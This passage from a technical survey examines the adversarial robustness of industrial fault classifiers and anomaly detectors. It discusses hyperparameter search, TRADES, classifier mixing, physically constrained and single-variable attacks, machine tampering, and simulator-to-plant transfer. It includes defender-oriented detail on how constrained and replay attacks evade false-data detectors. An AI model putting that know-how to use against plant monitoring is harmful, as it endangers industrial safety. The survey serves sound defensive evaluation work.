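| Medium | 0 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| High | 2.71 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 2.47 |

The next classifier therefore gets high weight decay. C has the most influence because the hypervolume is measured from the origin. A different reference point could lead the search to another part of the curve.

Partial evaluations save time by eliminating poor settings early. One schedule trains 27 candidates for one pass through the data, continues the best nine to three passes, and continues the best three of those to nine. That takes 27 + 18 + 18 = 63 passes, compared with 243 for training all 27 for nine passes. A search can also save time by training on part of the data or testing with a quicker attack. Researchers call this a multi-fidelity search, where fidelity means how closely the partial result matches the full one.

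### Can ordinary settings replace a defence?

Zhuo and colleagues tested MMTPE on safety-critical industrial datasets with mainstream machine-learning models. It was more efficient than other advanced search algorithms and found better models. More important for a plant, the tuned classifiers were competitive with advanced defensive methods. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. A plant could therefore train about ten ordinary candidates in the time needed for one adversarially trained network, although it would also have to attack each candidate to measure its robustness.

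The result is surprising because image classifiers usually have almost no robustness at the standard attack budgets after ordinary training. The size of the attack might explain the difference. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, gradient regularization worked well only against small attacks, and well-tuned ordinary models may also resist only small attacks. The type of model could also matter. Zhuo and colleagues describe some security properties as intrinsic to the model, and in one of the bearing studies a nearest-neighbour classifier withstood an attack that considerably degraded a random forest's performance.

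They also report correlations between hyperparameters and security. These correlations can help an experimenter choose which settings to try first, but they aren't proof that a setting causes the robustness. A search like TPE concentrates its trials around values that have done well, so several settings tend to change together. An experimenter has to vary one setting while holding the others constant to isolate its effect.

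Searching for robust models also makes weak tests more dangerous. If some settings cause gradient masking, a search scored with FGSM or PGD will tend to select those settings. The search needs at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, and the final models need a stronger test than the one used to select them.

Chance has a similar effect. If 50 models all have a true robust accuracy of 75% and each is tested on its own 1,000 independent windows, the highest score will be about 78%. The effect is smaller if all the models are tested on the same windows, but the operator should still retest the selected models on new data.

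### An earlier search with a limit on lost accuracy

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned two settings of adversarial training: the share of each training batch to attack and the budget of those attacks. They aimed for the highest robust accuracy while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below a chosen limit.

On SVHN, the photographed house numbers, their undefended network had a clean accuracy of 99.3% and a robust accuracy of 0.4% under PGD at 0.03 of the pixel range. These are the best defended models that a grid search found in 50 trials:

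| Limit on lost clean accuracy | Share attacked | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

The limit preserved almost 15 points of clean accuracy and reduced robust accuracy by less than two points. Robust accuracy did not rise smoothly with either setting, so the two models lie on separate peaks. It also collapsed when both settings were high. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the collapse to a network that was too small to learn from such strong attacks.

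TPE generally found good settings in fewer trials than a grid or random search, but all three methods were close to their best after about 50 trials. A grid is practical for two settings, but ten settings with three values each would require 59,049 trials, so methods that learn from earlier trials, such as TPE, become much more valuable.

Duesterwald and colleagues used TPE to optimize robustness alone, then discarded the models that lost too much clean accuracy. When the limit on accuracy loss was very tight, TPE and random search sometimes found no acceptable model. A two-objective search, like that of Zhuo and colleagues, also uses clean accuracy to choose each new trial, so it should waste fewer trials.

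### Weight decay and other neglected settings

Many papers on adversarial training barely discuss their ordinary settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that these settings differed widely between papers and could matter more than the new methods the papers proposed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, changed one setting at a time and tested the results with AutoAttack at 8/255:

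| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 | 85.9% → 86.1% | 46.4% → 52.2% |
| Slightly softened labels | 82.5% → 82.7% | 48.5% → 49.2% |
| Stored averages in the normalization layers during attacks | 82.5% → 83.5% | 48.5% → 48.8% |
| Adam, another method of updating the weights | 82.5% → 83.2% | 48.5% → 44.0% |
| Stopping the training attacks early | 82.5% → 86.5% | 48.5% → 46.6% |

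The network in the first row is larger than the others. It gained almost six points of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy, which improves the curve. The next two changes also improved it, raising both accuracies slightly. Stopping the attacks early moved the network along the curve, gaining four points of clean accuracy but losing about two of robust accuracy. Using Adam was a poor trade, gaining less than one point and losing more than four.

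To help, weight decay has to move the boundary by changing the weights relative to one another. Smaller weights alone aren't enough, because rescaling the whole score doesn't change a classifier's answers, as the two-sensor example showed. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005 left more distance between the boundary and the data. It also delayed overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. The low robust accuracy at 0.0001 was therefore avoidable, because it came from poor training and not from overlap between the classes.

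An engineer who tunes only for clean accuracy would miss this, because the three weight decay values that Pang and colleagues compared gave clean accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. Networks with low weight decay also learned faster at first and overfitted earlier, so a search that compared candidates after a few passes through the training data might eliminate the setting that was best after full training. Before relying on short runs, an engineer should train a few models in full and check that the early ranking holds.

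Testing with a quick attack can also distort the comparison between training settings. Stopping the training attacks early seemed to lower robust accuracy by 0.9 points under a ten-step PGD test, about half the drop measured with AutoAttack.

Some settings work well only together. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 images to 512, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 53.6% to 50.7%, but when they also raised the learning rate in proportion, it was 53.4%. TPE estimates l and g for each setting separately, so it may need many trials to find such a pair.

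Pang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets. A weight decay of 0.0005 is therefore a reasonable first value to try for a fault classifier, and the main lesson is to include weight decay in the hyperparameter search.

### TRADES and its balance setting

Some training methods have a setting for choosing a point on the curve. The best known is TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, which is based on a way of dividing up the errors a classifier makes under attack.

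A window counts towards the robust error if any change within the budget produces a wrong answer. Leaving the window unchanged is one of the options, so every window that the classifier already gets wrong counts. Among the windows it gets right, those within ε of the boundary between two answers count too, because the attacker can push them across it. No window belongs to both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

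where the boundary error is the share of windows that the classifier gets right but an attacker can change. In the earlier example with 1,000 windows, the classifier got 100 wrong and the attack changed 400 more, so the robust error was 10% + 40% = 50%.

This split gives a clearer picture of adversarial training on the Tennessee Eastman Process. These are the errors of the TCN under the most damaging attack at a budget of 0.30:

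| TCN | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10% | 71% | 81% |
| Trained on PGD with mixed budgets | 23% | 5% | 28% |

Most of the defended network's failures under attack are windows it misclassifies even without an attack. Giving attacked samples less weight in training might therefore lower the clean error by more than it raises the boundary error, which would improve accuracy both with and without attacks. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used equal amounts of clean and attacked data, so their benchmark does not test this.

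TRADES has one term in its loss for each kind of error:

L = l(f(x), y) + β · D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss. D measures the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original window and on an attacked one, x′, and PGD searches for the x′ that maximizes this difference. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. Ordinary adversarial training compares the attacked output with the correct label, whereas TRADES compares it with the output on the original window.

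With β at zero, this is ordinary training. As β grows, the network gives up correct answers to make its outputs more stable. Zhang and colleagues used β values from 0.1 to 5 for CIFAR-10, and tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD at 0.031 of the pixel range. Their accuracies correspond to these errors:

| β | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
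| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising β moves the network along the curve, with steadily less robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy rose about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 1 to 5 the gain was only about one point, and from 3 to 5 it was less than half a point. On MNIST digits, raising β across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

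A very high β would be dangerous in a plant because the most stable classifier always gives the same answer. If 90% of the training windows are normal, a classifier that always outputs "normal" has a boundary error of zero and a robust accuracy of 90%, but it misses every fault.

The best choice of β can depend on the attack used for testing. In another experiment with a larger network, Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 49.1% at β = 1 and 56.6% at β = 6 under PGD. Under their version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, robust accuracy was 84.0% at β = 1 and 81.2% at β = 6. That attack changed so few answers that it mostly measured clean accuracy, which was higher at β = 1, so choosing β by that attack would have selected the less robust model.

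It is less clear that TRADES improves the curve. Zhang and colleagues reported that their TRADES network had higher clean and robust accuracy than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but the two networks were trained with different settings. When Pang and colleagues used the same weight decay for both methods, PGD training had higher clean accuracy (87.4% versus 85.5%), while TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (53.8% versus 51.9%).

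The second term in TRADES doesn't need labels, which is useful for plants that have few. An engineer could use unlabelled recordings in that term without first guessing which fault, if any, they contain. Since most of those recordings show normal operation, they would do more to prevent false alarms under attack than missed faults.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A plant can also train an ordinary and a robust classifier separately and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the two sets of probabilities:

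mixed(x) = (1 − α) · ordinary(x) + α · robust(x)

The weight α on the robust classifier lies between 1/2 and 1. The ordinary classifier's probabilities are also replaced with 100% for its top answer and 0% for the rest. An attacked network is often already extremely confident in a wrong answer, so the change gives the attacker little extra influence, but it gives more weight to the network's correct answers on clean data.

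Here is how the mixture works at α = 0.6, again with invented probabilities:

| Window | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed, attacked | normal 1.00 | loss of feed 0.85, normal 0.10 | loss of feed 0.51, normal 0.46 |
| Warm cooling water, not attacked | warm cooling water 1.00 | normal 0.50, warm cooling water 0.40 | warm cooling water 0.64, normal 0.30 |

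The mixture classifies both windows correctly. On the attacked window, the robust classifier's confidence is high enough to outweigh the ordinary classifier's output. On the unattacked window, the robust classifier is wrong but has low confidence, so the ordinary classifier's correct output determines the result. If an attack on the cooling-water window made the ordinary classifier output "normal", the mixture would be wrong, but so would the robust classifier on its own.

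In general, an attacker can't change a correct answer if the robust classifier's lead for it stays at or above (1 − α)/α under every change within the budget. The required lead is 0.67 at α = 0.6 and 0.25 at α = 0.8. Below α = 1/2, it would exceed 1, the largest possible lead, so the ordinary classifier could always override the robust one. The operator can move the mixture along the curve towards the robust model by raising α, without retraining either network.

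The method depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues observed this in many robust image classifiers. They transform the robust classifier's scores with three adjustable numbers, which widens the gap between confident and unsure answers but almost never changes the top answer. After about an hour of attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, searching 512 combinations of these numbers took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

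Bai and colleagues tested the mixtures with AutoAttack and stronger attacks designed for this defence:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 58.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. This appears to be a better trade-off than choosing at random between the robust model and an ordinary one for each input, which gives roughly the average of their accuracies. If the ordinary model had 91% clean accuracy and no robustness, choosing it half the time would match the mixture's clean accuracy of about 83%, but robust accuracy would drop to about 21%.

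By the same comparison, a useful mixture of fault classifiers has to beat a random choice between the undefended and defended TCN, which would give 83.5% clean accuracy and about 45% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.30. The two networks differ by 13 points in clean accuracy, so there is a lot to recover. Whether a mixture can recover it depends on how confident the defended TCN is in its wrong answers. If it outputs "normal" with high confidence for subtle faults, the undefended TCN can't correct it.

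### Smaller attacks on windows near the boundary

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that changes how adversarial training treats the images that are easiest to attack. The network classifies these images correctly, but an attack with less than a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify them. Reducing the training attacks on these images had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

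Their method therefore uses a small, fixed budget for images near the boundary and the full budget for the rest. It also makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, then attacks both and blends the results. An added loss term trains the network to match its output on this blended image to its outputs on the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues intend this to make the output change gradually as the input changes, instead of forcing the network to treat every attacked version alike.

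They tested the method with AutoAttack at 8/255 and averaged three runs. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, large network | CIFAR-100, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% / 46.7% | 87.5% / 51.0% | 56.6% / 25.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% / 47.6% | 85.4% / 51.9% | 55.4% / 24.5% |
| Consistency training | 83.4% / 47.7% | 86.9% / 50.8% | 58.5% / 25.4% |
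| Robust Alignment | 83.7% / 47.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% | 58.5% / 25.7% |

Robust Alignment improves the curve compared with PGD training, gaining about one point on each measure for the small network on CIFAR-10. It leads consistency training, an earlier method that makes the network's outputs agree on two attacked versions of an image, by only about as much as results vary between runs. On the large network, TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy than Robust Alignment. These differences in robust accuracy are all much smaller than the six points Pang and colleagues gained from weight decay, so an engineer should tune the ordinary settings before trying a new training method.

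Wang and colleagues also combined their approach with a stronger existing method and compared the result with 11 other methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it came first, with 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, an average of 67.2. The second-place method scored 84.1% and 49.8%, an average of 66.9. The average weights clean and robust accuracy equally, so a plant operator who gives clean accuracy more weight could rank the second method first.

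In a fault classifier, the windows near the boundary would probably include many subtle faults, which a full-strength attack can make look normal. Using smaller attacks on those windows might keep the network from learning to ignore the faults' weak traces. But Robust Alignment can help only if enough windows are near the boundary. The fully trained TCN on the Tennessee Eastman Process lost about one point of accuracy between clean data and a budget of 0.06, so hardly any of the windows it classified correctly were that close to the boundary. The subtle faults may already have been on the wrong side, where Robust Alignment would not reduce the attacks. Counting the windows near the boundary throughout training, separately for each fault, would test this.

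## What could an attacker change in a real plant?

Most of the attacks so far could shift every reading in a window, each in whichever direction did the most damage. A real attacker may reach only a few instruments, or may have to keep the readings consistent to avoid detection. Robust accuracy is the share of windows classified correctly under every permitted change, so ruling out some changes cannot lower it. A defence then has fewer errors to prevent and may need to give up less clean accuracy.

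### How many sensors, and how far?

Suppose a classifier adds up 52 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each reading averages 0.25 under a fault and −0.25 in normal operation, and the classifier reports a fault when the sum is positive. These are its accuracies against different attackers:

| What the attacker can change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| 3 readings by 0.3 each | 95% |
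| 10 readings by 0.3 each | 92% |
| All 52 readings by 0.3 each | 36% |
| 3 readings by 5 each | 39% |

An attacker who can slightly shift all 52 readings can move every average to zero, whether or not there is a fault, and then no classifier does better than a coin toss. If the attacker can reach only ten readings and the operator knows which ones, the classifier can ignore them. This lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, to about 95%, and the attack then has no effect.

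An attacker who can set the readings of any three instruments to any value lowers the classifier's accuracy about as much as one who slightly shifts all 52, but the three-instrument attack is much easier to defend against. Capping each reading at two standard deviations from its mean raises accuracy under that attack from 39% to about 80% and hardly changes accuracy on unaltered readings, though it does not help against the small shifts.

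### Readings that have to agree

Many readings in a plant constrain each other. When a pipe splits in two, the flow before the split has to equal the sum of the flows after it, and a control system can reject readings that break this rule. An attacker who changes the reading before the split by δ₁ and the two readings after it by δ₂ and δ₃ can pass this check only if δ₁ = δ₂ + δ₃.

How much the check helps depends on how the classifier combines the meter readings. If its score is 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, an attacker who can change each reading by up to ε can shift the score by up to 4ε without the check and 3ε with it. If the score is x₁ − x₂ − x₃, which measures a leak, the check reduces the largest possible shift from 3ε to zero.

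However, the check can stop an attacker from faking a leak but not from hiding one, because it works only if the readings agreed to begin with. A real leak upsets the balance, and an attacker who wants to hide it has to restore the balance, so the altered readings pass the check.

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors of false data in a simulated power grid and a water-treatment testbed. The most restricted attacker controlled only some of the sensors, could not see the others, and had no access to the detector. It also had to respect linear physical rules and finish before the next reading. The grid detector was 98.3% accurate before the attack, but when the attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 of the 46 measurements, the detector recognized only 14%, 4% and 28% of the false data, respectively. In the water-treatment testbed, an attacker who controlled two, five or seven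 flow meters reduced the detector's accuracy from 97.2% to between 1% and 2%.

The rules limited how much false data the attacker could inject. At the water plant, the attacker's changes were about a tenth as large overall as those of an unrestricted attacker. Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker, which Li and colleagues attribute to the additional rules that came with the extra sensors.

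A smaller change may also do less harm. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, which uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, points out that altering attack data too much can turn it into a truly normal sample that has no effect on the plant. A test that counts every "normal" answer as a successful attack would therefore overstate the danger.

Other studies disagree about how much such rules help. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that, in data on network intrusions and phishing, up to 82% of the inputs altered by PGD broke the rules of their domain. Correcting the inputs to obey the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain. But *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that attacks designed to obey the rules caused errors more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on images.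 The results probably differ because correcting an altered input can undo the attack, while an attacker who accounts for the rules from the start can look for changes that obey them.

The effect also varies between plants. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), attacks that preserved the linear relations between sensors had an efficacy of 91.2% on a water-treatment testbed but only 25.6% on a water-distribution testbed, with the same limit on the overall change. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that attacks on power systems cannot be both highly effective and stealthy, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), nobody has measured, from the defender's side, how much a strict conservation law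 reduces the attacker's options. The Tennessee Eastman simulator would be a good place to measure this because its mass balances are known.

### Does the training attack have to be realistic?

Realistic attacks are slow to compute. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that some took between 4 and 22,650 times as long as unrealistic ones. They therefore tested whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic ones.

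For detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers), it did. None of the PGD samples obeyed the rules of network traffic, but training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets. The table shows clean performance, measured as the probability that botnet traffic looks more suspicious to the model than normal traffic:

| Dataset | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Trained on the realistic attack |
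|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Rbot | 63.5% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Virut | 80.0% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

Training on the realistic attack lowered clean performance more than training on PGD did, even though the realistic attack was allowed fewer changes. This is probably because Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it had fooled the model, so its changes were much smaller than the realistic attack's, about a quarter of the size on Virut. The comparison therefore doesn't show that realism itself caused the larger drop.

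Training on unrealistic attacks worked less well in other fields. On film reviews, training on misspelled words raised accuracy from 5.5% to 9.3% under a realistic attack that swaps words for synonyms. Training on the realistic attack itself raised it to 17.7%. For malware, training on unrealistic attacks brought little or no benefit, because the realistic attack made larger changes than the unrealistic ones, and in different directions.

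A classifier that withstands every change of up to 0.1 standard deviations also withstands the physically consistent changes within that limit, but it may have lost clean accuracy to resist changes that could never occur in a plant. It may still fail if an attacker moves one reading much further.

### Changing a single variable

Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) studied that kind of attacker in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*. The attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and can change one variable per sample. They tested the attack on the Tennessee Eastman Process, with normal operation and 21 faults, and on 1,941 steel plates with seven types of surface defect. Their neural network had a clean accuracy of 75.8% on the Tennessee Eastman data and 78.4% on the steel plates.

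On the Tennessee Eastman data, changing one variable by 10% of its value caused the network to misclassify 36.5% of the samples it had classified correctly, and a 20% change caused it to misclassify 62.6%. Robust accuracy was therefore about 48% and 28%, respectively. The variables were scaled from 0 to 1, so a 10% change to a reading in the middle of its range is one twentieth of the range.

They also compared the one-variable attack with FGSM and PGD, which had full access to the network and could change every variable. With the same limit on the overall size of the change, it came close to PGD on the Tennessee Eastman data and beat it on the steel plates. This limit favours concentrated changes more than the usual budget does. Moving one of 52 variables by 0.36 has the same overall size as moving all of them by 0.05, so the single variable can move about seven times as far.

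The steel-plate result also suggests that PGD was a weak test there. PGD's search space included single-variable changes, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as the single-variable attack. Gradient masking is one possible cause.

Some faults were much easier to disguise than others. Fault 7 was the hardest, while faults 15, 16 and 21 were the easiest, and the network was also less confident about them. Fault 4, warm cooling water at the reactor, was hard to turn into most other faults but easy to turn into fault 11. On average, about 31 variables could each cause that error on their own if changed far enough. Fault 11 is a random variation in the same cooling-water temperature, so the crew would still go to the right equipment.

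The matching defence trains on attacks that change only half the variables for each fault, those to which the loss is most sensitive. These are the differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Compared with | Tennessee Eastman | Steel plates |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | +0.63 | +0.16 |
| FGSM training on all variables | +2.27 | +1.76 |

The defence slightly improved clean accuracy, whereas FGSM training lowered it by about 1.6 points on both datasets. The defence also made the one-variable attack much less successful, although FGSM training protected better against larger changes.

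The improvement over the undefended network is too small to be convincing. On the steel plates, the gain of 0.16 points is a single sample out of about 580 in the test set. On the Tennessee Eastman data, the gain is about 21 samples out of 3,300. If one network is right and the other wrong on 4% of those samples, the margin of error is about ±0.7 points, so this gain could be due to chance too. We can be more confident that the defence did not greatly reduce accuracy. The adversarially trained networks of Pozdnyakov and colleagues lost 12 to 15 points, but they withstood shifts of 0.30 standard deviations in every reading.

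### Tampering with the machine itself

An attacker with a spanner doesn't need to falsify any data. Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, disturbed a ventilation fan in a Greek fibre factory in five ways during scheduled production stops. The fan's classifier uses four measures of vibration plus the motor's speed, temperature and current. It distinguishes normal operation from bearing faults, an unbalanced impeller and a cracked support, with a clean accuracy of 97.8%. The table shows its most common answer to each disturbance:

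| Disturbance | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor moved and turned slightly | Normal | 50.4% |
| Loose bolt on the motor's foot | Cracked support | 66.9% |
| Badly fitting shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Loose bearing cap | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Magnet attached to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count all of these as misclassifications and score the classifier worse the more often it gave its most common answer. By this measure, the magnet was the most successful attack. But a magnet on one blade unbalances the impeller, so the classifier's answer is arguably correct. A loose bearing cap classified as a bearing fault would also send the crew to the right part. The most worrying result is the badly fitting shaft, which the classifier usually labelled "normal". Moving the sensor caused false alarms on a healthy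 fan, with 35.8% of the answers being "cracked support".

As a defence, the researchers kept most of the network unchanged and trained a new final stage on labelled data from the faults and the disturbances. Five versions reached accuracies of 91.8% to 96.5% on a mixture of both. The original 97.8% comes from a test without disturbances, so the difference doesn't show how much the defence reduced accuracy on the original faults. Measuring that would require the new accuracy on those faults alone.

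The experiment used one fan and one training run per version. A classifier trained on one loose bolt may not recognize a different loose bolt, or the same one loosened further. The five disturbances imitate maintenance errors, not attacks designed to fool this network. They are still a useful test because readings from a real machine obey the laws of physics, so a consistency check would not reject them.

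### From a simulator to a sodium loop

In October 2026, Blakely tested how well simulator results predict results from a real facility. The study compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 data channels, and on a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, which has 143. All 11 detect faults but do not classify them.

The detectors belong to four families. The classical family uses statistical methods such as principal component analysis, and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and a recurrent network that forecasts the next readings. The other two families detect changes in the dependencies or causal links between channels. Each detector was trained only on undisturbed data from the process it monitored, with the same settings for both processes.

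Blakely wrote nine disturbances based on known weaknesses in the facility's controls and added them to recorded data. Seven also work on the simulator. In the April 2026 slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely explains that such disturbances are kept within limits because altered readings can each look acceptable but together have a significant effect.

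Each disturbance has four tiers of severity, scaled to the range of each channel:

| Tier | Where the altered values lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | Where the channel normally operates |
| 2 | Often far from normal operation, but within the channel's limits |
| 3 | Mostly close to the limits |
| 4 | Partly beyond the limits |

Most of these limits come from past data, so a disturbance that stays within them may still be physically impossible. The main results are for tier 2, where disturbances don't trigger ordinary limit alarms.

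Blakely set each detector's false-alarm rate to at most 0.1%. Both processes deliver a reading every 30 seconds, so this is about three false alarms a day for a detector that judges every reading. The table shows the share of disturbed time steps that the best detector in each family flagged:

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
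|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with missing data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
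| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the simulator, classical detectors flagged every disturbed time step in six of the seven disturbances. Blakely concludes that detection rates did not carry over to the real facility, but the drop varied widely between disturbances. At the facility, the best classical detectors still flagged every disturbed step in five of the seven, and in both disturbances that exist only there, but their rate on the flow oscillation fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural detectors did worse at the facility on five of the seven and never exceeded 0.12.

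The classical results look better than an operator could expect from any one detector, because each row reports the best of four classical detectors, and the best one can differ between rows. The neural results are the best of only two. An operator who ran all four classical detectors to get the best of each could have up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

The low neural detection rates may be less serious than they look. An hour-long disturbance covers 120 readings, so a detector that judges each one and flags 12% of them would raise about 14 alarms, which someone would probably notice. A detector that flags 1% would raise only about one alarm, which is easy to dismiss.

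No detector recognized the replay. The replayed readings were once genuine, so each of them looks normal. A fault classifier would have the same difficulty. If an attacker replaces the readings during a fault with an earlier window from normal operation, the classifier should label that window "normal". Adversarial training can't fix this. The plant would need other evidence, such as a secure timestamp or an instrument the attacker can't reach.

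A detector can also miss a disturbance because of what it measures. One classical method looks for sudden changes in the readings. At the real facility, it was no better than chance at detecting a constant offset, and it scored a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one. Yet it was almost perfect on four other disturbances. Choosing detectors by their average scores could therefore leave a plant with several that all miss the same attack.

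The simulator helped somewhat to predict which detectors would do better. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the rankings from the two processes had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. About 22% of detector pairs were ranked in opposite orders. These rankings combine all four tiers, and with tier 2 alone the evidence for a correlation across false-alarm rates was weak. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

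The study can't show that simulation caused the drop in detection, because a chemical process and a sodium loop differ in many other ways. The same settings also affect them differently. For example, several detectors average the 30 most unusual channels, which is more than half of the simulator's channels but only a fifth of the facility's. The disturbances are also simplified. Blakely added them to existing records, so the controllers could not react as they would in a running plant.

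Blakely also did not optimize the disturbances against any detector. An attacker who could observe a detector and adjust to it would probably be harder to catch, so even the perfect scores are weak evidence that a detector would catch a determined attacker. The study compares no defences and doesn't measure any loss of clean accuracy, so it can't show whether robustness would reduce clean accuracy more or less at a real facility than on a simulator.

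It does give a reason to doubt that a fault classifier with 72% robust accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman simulator would reach the same figure in a plant. Testing this would require correctly labelled recordings of real faults, which the sodium loop's records could not provide. Of their 2,796 labelled segments, 96.4% were steady operation, 3.4% were transitions, and none showed the facility in trouble.

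## How much robustness should an operator buy?

An operator has to choose a classifier without knowing whether anyone will attack it. Adversarial training makes the classifier less accurate when there is no attack, but reduces its errors during one. Whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks happen and how serious each kind of error is.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of samples that an attacker alters, c the average cost of an error on an unaltered sample, and A the average cost of an error on an attacked one. A classifier with clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r then has an expected cost per sample of

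(1 − q) · (1 − a) · c + q · (1 − r) · A

In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the undefended TCN had a clean accuracy of 90% and scored 31% under FGSM at a budget of 0.30. After adversarial training it scored 77% and 74%. The defence therefore adds 13 errors per 100 unaltered samples and prevents 43 per 100 attacked ones, so it lowers the expected cost if

q · 0.43 · A > (1 − q) · 0.13 · c

If errors under attack are as bad as ordinary ones, robustness is worthwhile only when q, the share of time the plant is under attack, exceeds 0.13/0.56, or about 23%. That is 85 days a year. If an error under attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the break-even share is about 0.3%, or 26 hours a year.

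The break-even share also depends on the attack. These are the values for the same two networks, using the accuracies that Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured:

| Attack | Undefended | Defended | Break-even, A = c | A = 10c | A = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.015 | 57% | 77% | 39% | 6.1% | 0.65% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.30 | 31% | 74% | 23% | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| Most damaging of six, ε = 0.30 | 19% | 72% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.24% |

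The break-even share depends far more on the cost ratio than on the choice of attack. Using the most damaging attack instead of FGSM lowers the share by about a fifth, while a tenfold increase in A lowers it by a factor of eight to ten.

An operator can also choose a defense that is less robust than full adversarial training. Combining rounding with FGSM training gave an accuracy of 89% on clean data and 42% under its most damaging attack at 0.30. If errors on attacked and clean samples cost the same, the undefended TCN would cost the least when attackers altered less than 4% of samples, the combination between 4% and 29%, and full adversarial training above 29%. If errors on attacked samples cost 100 times as much, those thresholds fall to 0.04% and 0.4%.

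The lower limit is very uncertain because it depends on a one-point difference in clean accuracy, and the undefended TCN's accuracy varied by about a point. The combination's measured robust accuracy may also be too high.

### Which errors does the plant pay for?

The benchmark contains far more faulty windows than a real plant would record, so an operator can't put its accuracies into the formula unadjusted. At a plant that runs normally 99% of the time, most of the cost comes from false alarms and a few missed faults, which may be very expensive.

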